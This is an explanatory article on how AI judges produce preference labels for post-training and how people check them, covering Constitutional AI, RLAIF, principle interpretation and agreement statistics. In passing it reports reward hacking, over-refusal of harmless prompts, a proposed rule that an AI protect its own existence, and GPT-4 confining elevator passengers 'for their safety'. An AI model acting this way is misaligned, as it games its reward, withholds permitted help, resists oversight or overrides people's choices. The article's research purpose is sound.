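# Human checks on AI-generated preference labels: principles, judge and data

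## How AI feedback replaces human labels, and what people still supply

In pre-training, developers train a conversational language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In post-training, they adjust it to make its answers useful, honest and safe. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so much of post-training relies on comparisons, in which someone looks at two responses to the same prompt and records which is better. That record is a preference label, and a training run can use tens or hundreds of thousands of them.

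At first people, usually crowdworkers, supplied the labels, and the method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers now often give the comparison to a second language model, the judge, along with written criteria, the principles. The judge's decisions are called AI feedback when developers use them to train a model. These labels are cheap and fast to produce, and developers can train on them without anyone having read them. It is still unclear how much to trust these labels and how much human checking it takes to find out.

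Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) was the first serious attempt to replace human labels, using a model's labels to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), from a group at Google, tested the replacement directly by training one model on human labels and another on AI labels, then asking people which they preferred. Both papers used models that are long obsolete, so their numbers are only of historical interest, but the sequence of steps they set out is still the best place to start.

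### From prompts to a trained model

The process begins with prompts, which are questions or partial conversations of the kind the finished model should handle. For each prompt, a model writes two responses; this model is usually an early version of the policy, the model being trained. A program then inserts the prompt, the two responses and a principle into a template that ends with a phrase such as "The answer is:", and sends the text to the judge.

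Developers can get a preference label without having the judge write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so developers can take the probabilities of "A" and "B" and rescale them to add up to one. This gives a soft label, such as 0.6 for response A and 0.4 for response B, whereas a hard label would record only that A won. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels. When they had the judge reason in writing before it answered, the reasoning usually committed it to one option, which pushed the probabilities to nearly 0 or 1. Policies trained on these raw values drifted towards extreme responses, so they limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6.

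The labels next train a preference model, which gives any single response a score, r. The link between scores and labels is one formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose response A scores 2 and response B scores 1. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the preference model predicts that A wins 73% of the time. Scores of 7 and 6 give the same prediction, since only the gap matters. Training then penalizes the prediction according to the label. If the label is A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the label is B, the penalty is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. The formula treats a mistaken label the same as a correct one. With a soft label of 0.6 for A, the best-fitting gap is about 0.41.

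The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy writes new responses, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Without some restraint, this can produce text that reads badly but scores well, which researchers call reward hacking. Lee and colleagues therefore maximised (1 − β) × score − β × divergence, where divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. β, which they set at 0.05, controls how much divergence counts relative to the score.

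Some methods leave out the preference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs. It keeps the sigmoid formula but scores a response by how much more probable the policy makes it than the starting model did, so training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open Swiss language model, notes that such methods are used because reinforcement learning needs careful tuning and a lot of computation. It also warns that training on pairs can lower the probability of both responses.

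Lee and colleagues tried a different shortcut, in which the judge rated each response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The reward was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a preference model, when both methods used the same small judge. This may be partly because a preference model becomes less accurate as the policy changes. Both shortcuts still depend on the judge, since DPO learns from its labels and direct scoring uses its ratings at every step.

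### Constitutional AI and its human inputs

Bai and colleagues wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, without paying people to label harmful text. They started from a model trained only to be helpful, which would therefore answer dangerous questions. They gave it a harmful prompt, then had it criticise its own response under a principle and rewrite the response accordingly. They did this critique and rewrite four times per prompt, drawing each principle at random from a list of 16, and fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the rewrites.

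That fine-tuned model then wrote the response pairs. The judge compared each pair under one of 16 principles, again drawn at random. One principle asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. This produced 182,831 harmlessness labels, one per prompt, none made by a person.

In the abstract, Bai and colleagues write that "the only human oversight is provided through a list of rules or principles". This is accurate for labels for harmful outputs, which the preceding sentence discusses, but it would be badly wrong as a description of the whole project. They acknowledge this openly in the body of the paper.

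| What people supplied | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 16 for the rewrites, 16 for the comparisons | Guiding the rewrites and the judge |
| Helpfulness labels | 135,296 comparisons | Training the preference model |
| Red-teaming prompts | 42,496, to which a model added 140,335 | Drawing out harmful responses |
| Test questions | 438 comparisons | Testing whether models could act as judges |
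| Final comparisons | 10,274 on helpfulness and a further 8,135 | Measuring the trained models |

The largest human contribution is the helpfulness labels, which make up about 43% of the comparisons that trained the preference model. Human feedback on helpfulness had also produced the starting assistant. In the version with written reasoning, that assistant served as the judge, so human labels had shaped the model meant to replace human labellers. The researchers also wrote worked examples for the judge's prompt.

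Crowdworkers wrote the red-teaming prompts to bait a model into saying something harmful. One attraction of the method was that it could reduce this unpleasant work, but it still needed realistic attacks to start with.

The 438 test questions are the project's closest thing to a check on the judge. The researchers had written 221 of them for an earlier paper, and added 217 harder ones because models had become too good at the first set. The new questions included cases where an evasive answer should lose to a harmless and useful one. When the largest models reasoned in writing, they did nearly as well on this test as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, which was the justification for letting a model do the labelling.

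Crowdworkers then talked to the finished assistants and chose between their responses. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the assistants trained with AI feedback less harmful than those trained with human feedback. The result is real, but the comparison was not quite fair to the human labels. The crowdworkers who supplied those labels had picked the more harmless response, which probably rewarded evasive refusals. For the final comparisons, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful response over an evasive one when both were equally harmless, so the human-feedback assistants were judged by a different standard from the one used in their training. It is hard to say how much of the gap this explains. It does show that changing a written instruction, which takes minutes with AI feedback, can leave a large stock of human labels out of date.

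Bai and colleagues also warned that, by reducing the need for human feedback, their method could make it easier for developers to train and release systems that people have not thoroughly observed or tested.

### Human labels against AI labels

Lee and colleagues set out to isolate the effect of replacing the labeller, which Constitutional AI could not do because it changed several things at once. They used existing datasets of human-labelled pairs for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task they trained one preference model on the original human labels and another on labels from a judge, then ran reinforcement learning against each. The judge was the large version of PaLM 2, a model family Google released in 2023, and the policy was the smallest version. The baseline was the same small model after supervised fine-tuning alone.

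They asked the judge to answer "1" or "2" and extracted the log-probabilities of those two tokens. They then exponentiated these and rescaled them to sum to 1, which gave a soft label. For example, log-probabilities of −0.5 and −0.9 become 0.6 and 0.4. Since the order of the responses can sway a judge, they ran every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results. If a response got 0.6 in the first run and 0.7 in the second, its final label would be 0.65.

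Three human raters assessed each of about 2,000 sets of responses, for some 18,000 ratings in all. The "length-adjusted" figures estimate what the raters would have chosen if the responses had been equally long.

| Outcome, as human raters judged it | AI feedback | Human feedback | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the baseline | 71% | 73% | – |
| Summaries, length-adjusted | 59% | 61% | – |
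| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the baseline | 63% | 64% | – |
| Helpful dialogue, length-adjusted | 61% | 61% | – |
| Harmless dialogue: share of harmless responses | 88% | 76% | 64% |

The small gaps on summaries and helpfulness are not statistically significant. In direct comparisons, raters split 50–50 on summaries and 52–48 on helpfulness. AI feedback did significantly better on harmlessness. The judge was therefore an adequate substitute for the crowdworkers on these three tasks.

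Both kinds of training produced longer summaries, averaging 164 and 161 characters against 132 for the baseline. At equal length, the advantage of AI feedback over an even split falls from 21 points to 9, so more than half of the apparent improvement in summaries seems to have come from length. The comparison between human and AI labels still holds, because both lose about the same amount.

Lee and colleagues also checked the labels directly. On summaries, the judge's labels with its best prompt matched those of the human annotators 78% of the time. This figure covers only pairs where the annotator expressed high confidence with a rating at either end of the scale, and those pairs are presumably easier. The judge then labeled the full training set, including the doubtful pairs, so its agreement there may well have been lower.

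The preference model trained on AI labels matched held-out human preferences on summaries 74.2% of the time, against 79.3% for the one trained on human labels, yet the policies trained with them tied. Lee and colleagues concluded that a preference model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to its usefulness, and that the real test is to train a policy with it and ask people to judge the results.

AI feedback is attractive largely because it is cheap. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67, about eleven times as much. The AI figure assumes GPT-4 at its 2023 price, with two runs per pair. The human figure assumes 304 words of reading at a commercial annotation service's rate of about $0.11 per 50 words. The estimates leave out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the judge. The prices are old, but cheaper computation does not reduce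 human reading time, and responses have grown longer. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators compared pairs of long research reports and were advised to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair. The organisers flagged and resampled any pair that took under three minutes. At the advised pace, a thousand labels take roughly 170 to 250 hours of work.

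Lee and colleagues still held that trained human experts, rather than AI labelers, should remain the standard for medicine, law and employment.

### How much labelling is automatic now

According to recent accounts from open projects, which publish their training recipes, people have little direct involvement in individual preference labels. The projects do this in different ways, and commercial laboratories may work differently.

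The Swiss *Apertus* team split its prompts by topic. For uncontroversial topics it used an existing preference model that other developers had trained on 26 million pairs curated by people and models. That model reflects some human judgements, but people made them for someone else's purposes. For controversial topics the team wrote a charter of 11 articles and had a judge, the open model Qwen3-32B, rate each response against it from 1 to 9. It surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter, and on average 97% of the answers that took a side were favourable.

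The reported test of the judge used no human labels. The team used Qwen3-32B to make a good response worse in successive steps, then checked whether the judge's scores tracked the number of steps. This test can expose a judge that misses obvious deterioration, but it gives little assurance that the judge would rank two competent answers on, say, immigration as Swiss residents would.

*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, built preference pairs for its reasoning models without a judge. Each of the 200,000 pairs had one response from a strong model (Qwen3 32B) and one from a much weaker model (Qwen3 0.6B), and the strong model's response was labelled as better. The labels rest on the assumption that the stronger model gives the better response. No model compared the responses, so this is not strictly AI feedback. The institute's earlier Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models had used judges for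 preference pairs, and the non-reasoning version of Olmo 3 added some judge-made labels back.

The team used a judge later in training the reasoning models, during reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. For mathematics, code and precise instructions, programs checked the answers using fixed rules or test cases. For general chat, about a fifth of the prompts, the judge scored each response between 0 and 1, sometimes comparing it with a reference answer. At the end of the earlier stages, people on the team also asked candidate models informal questions as a "vibe test" alongside the benchmarks.

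Even the standard of correctness can come from a model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses 100,000 data points to compare ways of training judges, and its "gold-standard" annotations come from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. This is reasonable for a controlled experiment because it gives judges and policies one fixed target. But the experiment then measures how closely a judge matches gpt-oss-120b, not how closely gpt-oss-120b matches human judgments.

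When people still compare responses, they tend to use small samples. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared judges with human experts on 100 samples, each annotated by three experts. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three non-experts recruited internally did a blind comparison of 150 pairs of responses from the trained and original models. By majority vote, they preferred the trained model's response in 76 pairs and the original model's in 13, and judged the other 61 to be ties.

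### Principles, judge, data

There is good reason to have people check the labels as well as the finished model. The tie between the two summary policies in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* gives some support to the view that the labels must have been good enough if people like the model. But people can test the model only after the developer has paid for the training. The test covers only the prompts that somebody thought to include, and a disappointing score does not identify the step that went wrong. Raters can also reward the wrong thing, as they apparently did with longer summaries.

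An AI label is trustworthy only to the extent that it meets three conditions. The principles have to express what the people responsible for the model want. The judge has to apply those principles as those people would. And the prompts and responses that the judge labels have to resemble the ones used to compare its labels with human labels.

Suppose a developer wants medical answers that are honest about uncertainty. If the principles cover only clarity and helpfulness, a judge that applies them perfectly will favour confident answers. If the developer adds honesty about uncertainty to the principles, the judge may still rate a long string of caveats as honest. And if the judge agrees with doctors on questions about colds and sprains, that is only weak evidence that its labels are reliable on drug interactions in cancer patients.

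Evidence that one condition holds does not show that the others do. The Swiss survey is evidence about the principles, but it did not compare the judge's choices with people's. The 438 questions of Bai and colleagues test the judge, but the researchers wrote those conversations themselves, whereas the judge labelled responses that a model had written to red-teaming prompts. The 78% agreement on summaries was measured on pairs where the annotators were sure of their choice, but the judge also labelled pairs where they were unsure.

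## The written principles and how a judge reads them

Only people can say whether the written principles are the right ones and whether the judge applies them as their writers intended.

### Choosing the principles

Bai and colleagues write in a footnote that they chose their principles "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way for research purposes", and that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them and adapt them to the place and purpose of each deployment. They also point out that no developer can avoid choosing principles. A developer that trains on human labels chooses them too, but they are implicit in tens of thousands of decisions that nobody can feasibly summarise.

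The choice of criterion can change which model ranks best. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, trained a small judge to compare responses under any criterion a user supplies, then used it to rank 12 models. DeepSeek-R1 came first for detailed analysis and last for concision, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse. Both criteria are reasonable, so someone has to decide which to use.

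Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public for principles in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. According to *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), around 1,000 US adults submitted over 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes on Polis, an online platform where participants vote on each other's proposals. That is about 38 votes per person, so a typical participant voted on only a small part of the list. The organisers kept statements that reached a threshold of agreement within the opinion groups they had identified, then reworded them as instructions of the form "Choose the response that is more X".

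He and colleagues, drawing on legal theory, criticize the result. Participants proposed both that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations and that developers should not train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Another proposal was that the AI must protect its own existence at all costs. The developers filtered out many such entries, but conflicts remained, such as between being as helpful as possible and avoiding risk. In lawmaking, elections, courts and public records help separate bad-faith proposals from unpopular minority views, but here the developers did the sorting themselves.

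OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had been running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide. Their views largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI adopted changes based on the disagreements. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as evolving and public input as one way to revise it. The public's role is consultative, since OpenAI still writes the text and decides which objections should change it.

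High approval is hard to interpret because people can support the same principle while reading it differently. He and colleagues note that vague drafting helps legislators reach agreement, because each of them can vote for the meaning they prefer. Surveys may well work the same way. Almost everyone can support an assistant that respects human dignity, and such broad wording may partly explain the very high approval for the Swiss charter. A process that keeps only widely supported statements will also tend to select ones people can read in different ways, which leaves more for the judge to decide.

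The way organisers put the question also affects people's answers. He and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants chose rules for AI without knowing how those rules would affect them. Not knowing made them more concerned with fairness and more willing to protect the worst-off.

Developers can also infer principles from choices people have already made. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model reads labelled pairs and proposes principles that might explain the labels. The developer then tests whether those principles can reproduce the labels. This could be a useful audit, since a developer might discover, for example, that its labels mostly reward bullet points.

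Very different lists of principles can fit the same labels about equally well. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had two models infer principles from one dataset of human preferences. The lists reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of the human choices held back for testing. One list contained principles about relationships and understanding the user's concern, while the other contained principles in favour of inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice on cash flow. A reader cannot tell from these scores which list, if either, describes why people chose as they did.

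Some inferred principles reflect little more than coincidence. In another run by Clifford and colleagues, the median principle applied to about two of the 520 training pairs (0.4%) and was right every time. On new pairs, the median accuracy was about 60%. People therefore need to test an inferred principle on new pairs before treating it as a description of anyone's values, and they still have to decide whether they endorse it.

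### From a list to a choice

Clifford and colleagues divide the process of producing labels from principles into three roles. The discoverer proposes the principles, which people do in ordinary Constitutional AI. The annotator records, for each principle separately, whether it favours response A, favours response B or does not apply. The executor combines these votes into one label. When a developer puts the whole list in the judge's prompt, the judge performs the last two roles at once, and nobody can see how it applied each principle or combined the results.

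Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and wants the answer in a sentence or two. Response A is a numbered list of eight detailed steps. Response B is two sentences about blotting the stain and rinsing it in cold water. The three principles below come from a list that a model generated for Clifford and colleagues. The accuracy figures, which are invented, represent how often each principle has matched human choices.

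| Prefer the response that… | Vote | Past accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| provides more detailed actionable steps | A | 62% |
| uses a list format for clarity | A | 58% |
| uses clearer and more direct language | B | 70% |

The principles on detail and formatting favor A, and the one on directness favors B. An executor that counts votes therefore chooses A, while one that follows the most accurate applicable principle, directness, chooses B. Both have read the principles correctly, but the list doesn't specify whether directness should outweigh the other two together, so the label depends on which executor is used.

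A judge with the whole list in its prompt could choose either response. It might also choose B because the user asked for a sentence or two, a reason none of the principles mentions. That label would probably be right, but it would come from the judge's own preferences rather than the list. Clifford and colleagues say of their results generally that when a judge does well with a poor list, some of its accuracy comes from unwritten preferences.

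Bai and colleagues gave the judge one randomly chosen principle at a time, which avoided conflicts within a comparison. Different principles can still produce conflicting labels across the training data. Suppose that, in a set of similar pairs, one principle gives the detailed response a label of 0.6 in half the pairs and another gives it 0.4 in the rest. The average label is 0.5, so equal scores for the two responses fit the data best. The developer has in effect given the two principles equal weight, perhaps without meaning to.

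Clifford and colleagues measured how much the executor matters. They tested all 18 combinations of three public human-preference datasets and six language models, with 30 principles in each list. Given the same list, a judge and a majority vote chose the same response 73.4% of the time, which is not very high, since two coin flips would agree 50% of the time. The judge matched the human choices 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.7% for the majority vote.

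They then tried to improve the principles by testing each candidate on up to 100 labelled pairs and dropping any that rarely applied or did little better than chance. A model rewrote the marginal ones after seeing examples where they succeeded and failed. The rewritten principles often contain exceptions, such as "unless brevity is requested" in a principle that favours concrete examples. If the first two principles in the shirt example had that exception, neither would apply, and both executors would choose B.

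With the refined lists, agreement between the judge and the majority vote rose to 78.4%, but the margins of error before and after refinement overlap, so the improvement is not certain. More than a fifth of the labels still depended on whether the judge or the majority vote applied the lists. The gap between the two in matching human choices also narrowed, to 64.6% for the majority vote and 65.5% for the judge.

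A developer can label the same pairs with two executors and have people read the pairs where the labels differ, since many of these will be cases that the principles fail to settle. Clifford and colleagues similarly recommend that people revise the principles behind unstable labels before training. Agreement between executors is weaker evidence, because both may be combining the same mistaken votes.

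### The same words, read by different models

The votes depend on the model. Clifford and colleagues gave six models the same 60 principles. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they favoured the same response 72.2% of the time with the original principles and 73.0% with the refined ones, so refining the principles barely improved agreement. A single model's votes matched across repeated runs 80.5% of the time. Using different models therefore adds about eight percentage points of disagreement to the roughly 20 already found between runs of one model.

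Agreement between individual pairs of models also varied widely around the averages. With the original principles, pairs that included GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six models, agreed 65% to 67% of the time, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed 80% of the time. The test did not include the most capable current models, which may agree more often. But models can agree because they share a misreading, so people still need to compare the models' votes with what the principles were intended to mean.

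He et al. found similar problems in rules that they adapted from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude. They asked five open models whether responses in real conversations complied with each of 56 rules. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", that happened in more than 85% of them. This rule is hard to apply to an answer about spreadsheet formulas, for example, because most such answers indicate no desire of any kind.

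The five models also differed in how they read the rules. He and colleagues compared each model's ordinary verdicts with those it gave when told to read a rule broadly or narrowly. All five leaned towards broad readings overall, though by different amounts, and most leaned towards narrow readings of certain rules, including one against toxicity, racism and sexism. A developer that upgrades its judge may therefore change its labels even if its principles stay the same. It would be sensible to repeat the human check on at least a sample of pairs whenever the judge changes.

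Judges also seem to follow popular taste even when a developer gives them a different criterion. Jia and colleagues used 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a site where users choose between responses from two models, limited to creative and everyday requests without a technically correct answer. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote some criteria favouring one response and some favouring the other. Judges then had to pick the response that fitted the criteria they received.

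| Judge | Criteria favour the user's original choice | Criteria favour the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.3% | 85.2% |

Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to training, which seems to leave judges with the average preferences of the crowd. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o wrote less convincing criteria for responses that people had disliked. But a much smaller model that Jia and colleagues trained for the task scored 97.0% and 97.5% in the two conditions, so the criteria did contain enough information to identify the right response. That model may still have learned the quirks of GPT-4o's criteria. The test is also somewhat artificial because users did not state any of the criteria themselves.

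Judges made more errors when the criteria conflicted. In the condition where the criteria favoured the rejected response, Jia and colleagues replaced a minority of them with criteria that favoured the chosen response. They counted a judge as correct if it still followed most of the criteria. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 72.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 63.8%. The test resembles Clifford and colleagues' comparison of judges with majority votes, and GPT-4.1's result is close to the 73% they reported.

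This is a particular problem for principles that ask for something unpopular, such as bluntly correcting the user. If a developer tests its judge only on pairs where the better answer is also the more likeable one, the judge can pass without using the principle. People should therefore include pairs where the principle and popular taste favour different responses.

### Narrowing the range of readings

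Courts have long dealt with ambiguous rules, and He and colleagues borrowed some of their methods to write 12 interpretive strategies for judges. One is to stick closely to the text, another is to read the rule broadly in light of its purpose, and the other ten come from more specific canons, the conventions American courts use to read statutes.

They measured disagreement with entropy. If a share p of the verdicts is "complies" and the rest are "does not comply", then:

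H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. With 12 verdicts, one dissenter gives an H of about 0.41 and three give about 0.81.

In one experiment, He and colleagues took the five rules that had caused the most disagreement among their five models and tested them on 5,000 conversations. Each model judged every conversation without a strategy and then with each of the 12 strategies. Disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models had no strategy. Many strategies reduced disagreement over a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

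Restricting the permitted readings of a rule can raise entropy, although He et al. argue that it can only lower it or leave it unchanged. If ten of 12 readings lead to "complies" and two to "does not comply", the entropy is 0.65, but it rises to 1 if a developer then permits only one reading from each side. Developers need to test an interpretive instruction on their own rules. People also need to check that the favoured reading is the one they intended, because five judges can agree perfectly on an overly literal interpretation.

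The other experiment changed the rules and kept the judge fixed. Qwen2.5-32B judged each conversation under all 12 strategies, and a smaller model rewrote five contested rules to reduce disagreement among those judgments. In the simpler version, the smaller model wrote ten revisions per round, and He and colleagues kept the one with the lowest entropy. In the other, they trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning, rewarding agreement and penalising large changes to the wording. The table gives shortened versions of the best revisions and their average entropy on 5,000 new conversations.

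| Original: a response must… | Revised: a response must… | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | not infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
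| minimise overall threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimise long-term risks for humanity | prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large reductions. For the rule on overall threats, the original figure is equivalent to one of the 12 verdicts differing from the rest in every conversation, and the revised figure to one differing in about 8% of conversations. However, all 12 verdicts on each conversation came from the same model, so the experiment does not show that different models would agree on the new wording.

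Some of the gain also seems to come from weaker requirements. Three of the five revisions replace a duty to do something with a duty to avoid something. For example, it is debatable whether a cake recipe opposes torture, but it plainly does not promote it. He and colleagues asked seven people to compare the wordings and selected revisions that most of them thought had kept substantially the same meaning. That judgment seems generous for the torture principle, because a neutral account of a massacre would satisfy the revised version and arguably break the original.

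Weaker rules can also be less useful for preference labels. He and colleagues had their judges assess responses one at a time, but a preference label requires a choice between two. If almost every response satisfies a rule, it will rarely distinguish between two responses, and the label will depend on the judge's own preferences. Before adopting a clearer wording, people should therefore read pairs on which the old and new versions lead to different labels, and check how often the new version gives no preference.

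### Decided cases and orders of priority

A developer can also show the judge correctly labeled examples. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares alignment with the way courts use precedent. In his account, each decided case makes the underlying rule more specific by applying it to particular facts and settling some of its ambiguities. One decided case about a user who asked for a short answer could settle the red wine example.

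Several rules can fit the same cases. If an example favors a short answer to a household question from a user who asked for brevity, the judge might conclude that short answers are better whenever the user requests them, or that they are better for household questions. Caputo notes that when precedents support more than one rule, human judges turn to considerations such as justice, policy or principle, and then give reasons that guide later decisions. Developers can attach reasons to their examples too. Caputo and his colleagues complain that current constitutions have no equivalent of a legislative history, which might help resolve ambiguities.

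People then have to test whether the judge has learned the right rule from the cases. They can use a new pair of answers that the possible rules would rank differently. Here, the pair might be a short and a full answer to a household question from someone who wants full instructions. If the judge still prefers the short answer, it has learned the wrong rule.

Another remedy is to rank the principles, so that the higher one wins whenever two conflict. A strict ranking is easy for people to read. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree for a ranking of 29 principles needs 59 end points, whereas one that exactly reproduces a majority vote needs at least 16,384. However, one high-ranking principle can override any number of lower ones. With the refined principles, following the most accurate applicable principle matched human choices 62.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% for majority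 voting.

Ranking the principles also doesn't clarify what they mean. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are already ranked, with a robot required to prevent harm to humans first and obey their orders second. He et al. had GPT-4 operate an imaginary elevator under these laws, after passengers had mentioned a deadly virus outbreak and a strict lockdown. When a couple insisted on going to the lobby, GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their safety. It later released them on the grounds that further confinement would probably do more harm than good.

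GPT-4 followed the ranking, but the problem was how it interpreted "harm". If a judge interprets the top principle broadly, that principle can override every one below it, so people need to look closely at the cases where it overrides another. They also have to decide whether the order is right, since checking that the judge applies it consistently won't show this.

### Recording how each label was made

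A developer can make disputes easier to settle by recording the steps behind each label. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, did this for labels about when a model should refuse. They used Llama-3.3-70B to answer fixed questions about each prompt and response, such as the topic, whether the user wants a specific method, and whether the response is a refusal. Eight hand-written rules convert the answers into one of five verdicts, which have a fixed order from best to worst:

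1. helpful compliance
2. justified refusal
3. partial compliance
4. unjustified refusal
5. harmful compliance

The response with the better verdict wins. If the verdicts tie or no rule applies, the pair gets no label. The system stores every answer, so anyone can recompute a label without running the language model again. Lyu and Rahmani reproduced all 465 of their training labels this way. A program also confirmed that no two rules can give the same response different verdicts. No rule applied to 476 of the 5,120 possible combinations of answers.

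In one recorded pair, the user asked for examples of boring and entertaining lawyer advertising. One response gave them and the other declined. The model had classified the topic as benign, so the rules gave the first response the verdict "helpful compliance" and the second "unjustified refusal". A reviewer who disagrees can identify whether the classification, the rule or the order of the verdicts is wrong. An ordinary judge might write an explanation, but the reviewer couldn't be sure that the label followed from it.

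The rules can still be wrong. For example, someone might ask how to store medicines safely at home because a relative is suicidal. If the model records the topic as self-harm and notes that the user wants a method, the rules will treat any useful answer as harmful compliance and any refusal as justified, so the label will favour the refusal. Lyu and Rahmani acknowledge that this rule does not distinguish harmful instructions from a safe alternative. A reviewer could use the record to trace the mistake, but only after someone notices that the label is bad.

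The recorded answers can be wrong too. Six people answered the questions about the prompts for a sample of 200, and Lyu and Rahmani used the most common human answer as the reference. The model's answers matched the reference on 94% of the usable items for whether the user wanted a specific method, but on only 76% for whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions. In all 43 mistakes on the second question, the model recorded a request for steps where the raters did not. On sensitive topics, this mistake can make an unnecessary refusal look justified. Lyu and Rahmani did not measure how often it changed the final label.

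The model also failed to give usable answers for eight prompts. All eight were among the 22 that the dataset marked as harmful requests about self-harm, and the model refused or offered support instead of classifying them. The overall success rate of 96% does not show that these failures were all in one category, so people need to check the missing labels as well as the ones the system produced.

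Lyu and Rahmani also used the same language model as an ordinary judge, with a plain-language version of the same rules. The two methods disagreed on 93 (21%) of the 443 pairs where both gave a preference. Policies trained on the recorded labels refused 40.5% of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, compared with 45.6% for policies trained on the judge's labels. Both sets of policies refused toxic prompts at about the same rate. The rule-based system selected the pairs, so these results do not show that its labels are better in general. The human raters had read only the prompts, so nobody had checked the recorded answers about the responses, including whether a response was a refusal.

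## Measuring whether the judge labels as people would

The most direct check on a judge is to have people label some of the same pairs and compare the answers. The developer draws a random sample from the pairs the judge will label, since hand-picked pairs are often clearer than typical ones. Two or more people label each pair using the same principles as the judge. They don't see the judge's answers, which could sway them, and a program shuffles the order of the responses in each pair. The developer should decide in advance how to count ties, because this can change the result a lot.

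The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which the judge and the people give the same answer. It can overstate how well the judge matches people when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose a dataset usually lists the stronger model's response first, and the judge and the people each pick the first response 80% of the time. If their choices were unrelated, they would both pick the first response on 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and the second on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68% by chance.

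Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement in this example is 68%, so if the judge and the people agree on 75% of pairs, kappa is (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22. If both had picked each response half the time, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 75% would give a kappa of 0.5.

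The same gap appears in real data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, checked the judge GPT-5-nano against volunteers who chose the more helpful of two answers to Reddit questions. Three people labelled 60 pairs from a cooking forum, and three labelled 60 from an engineering forum. The figures exclude ties.

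| Comparison | Cooking: agreement | Cooking: kappa | Engineering: agreement | Engineering: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 and judge | 75.0% | 0.48 | 78.0% | 0.55 |
| Annotator 2 and judge | 80.0% | 0.30 | 72.5% | 0.23 |
| Annotator 3 and judge | 61.8% | 0.22 | 61.7% | 0.25 |
| Between annotators, average | 77.2% | 0.30 | 69.3% | 0.25 |

On the cooking pairs, the judge agreed more often with the second annotator than with the first, but its kappa with the second was much lower. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 71% with the second annotator and 52% with the first. With 60 pairs or fewer, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of at least ten points, so these results are weak evidence about these particular volunteers.

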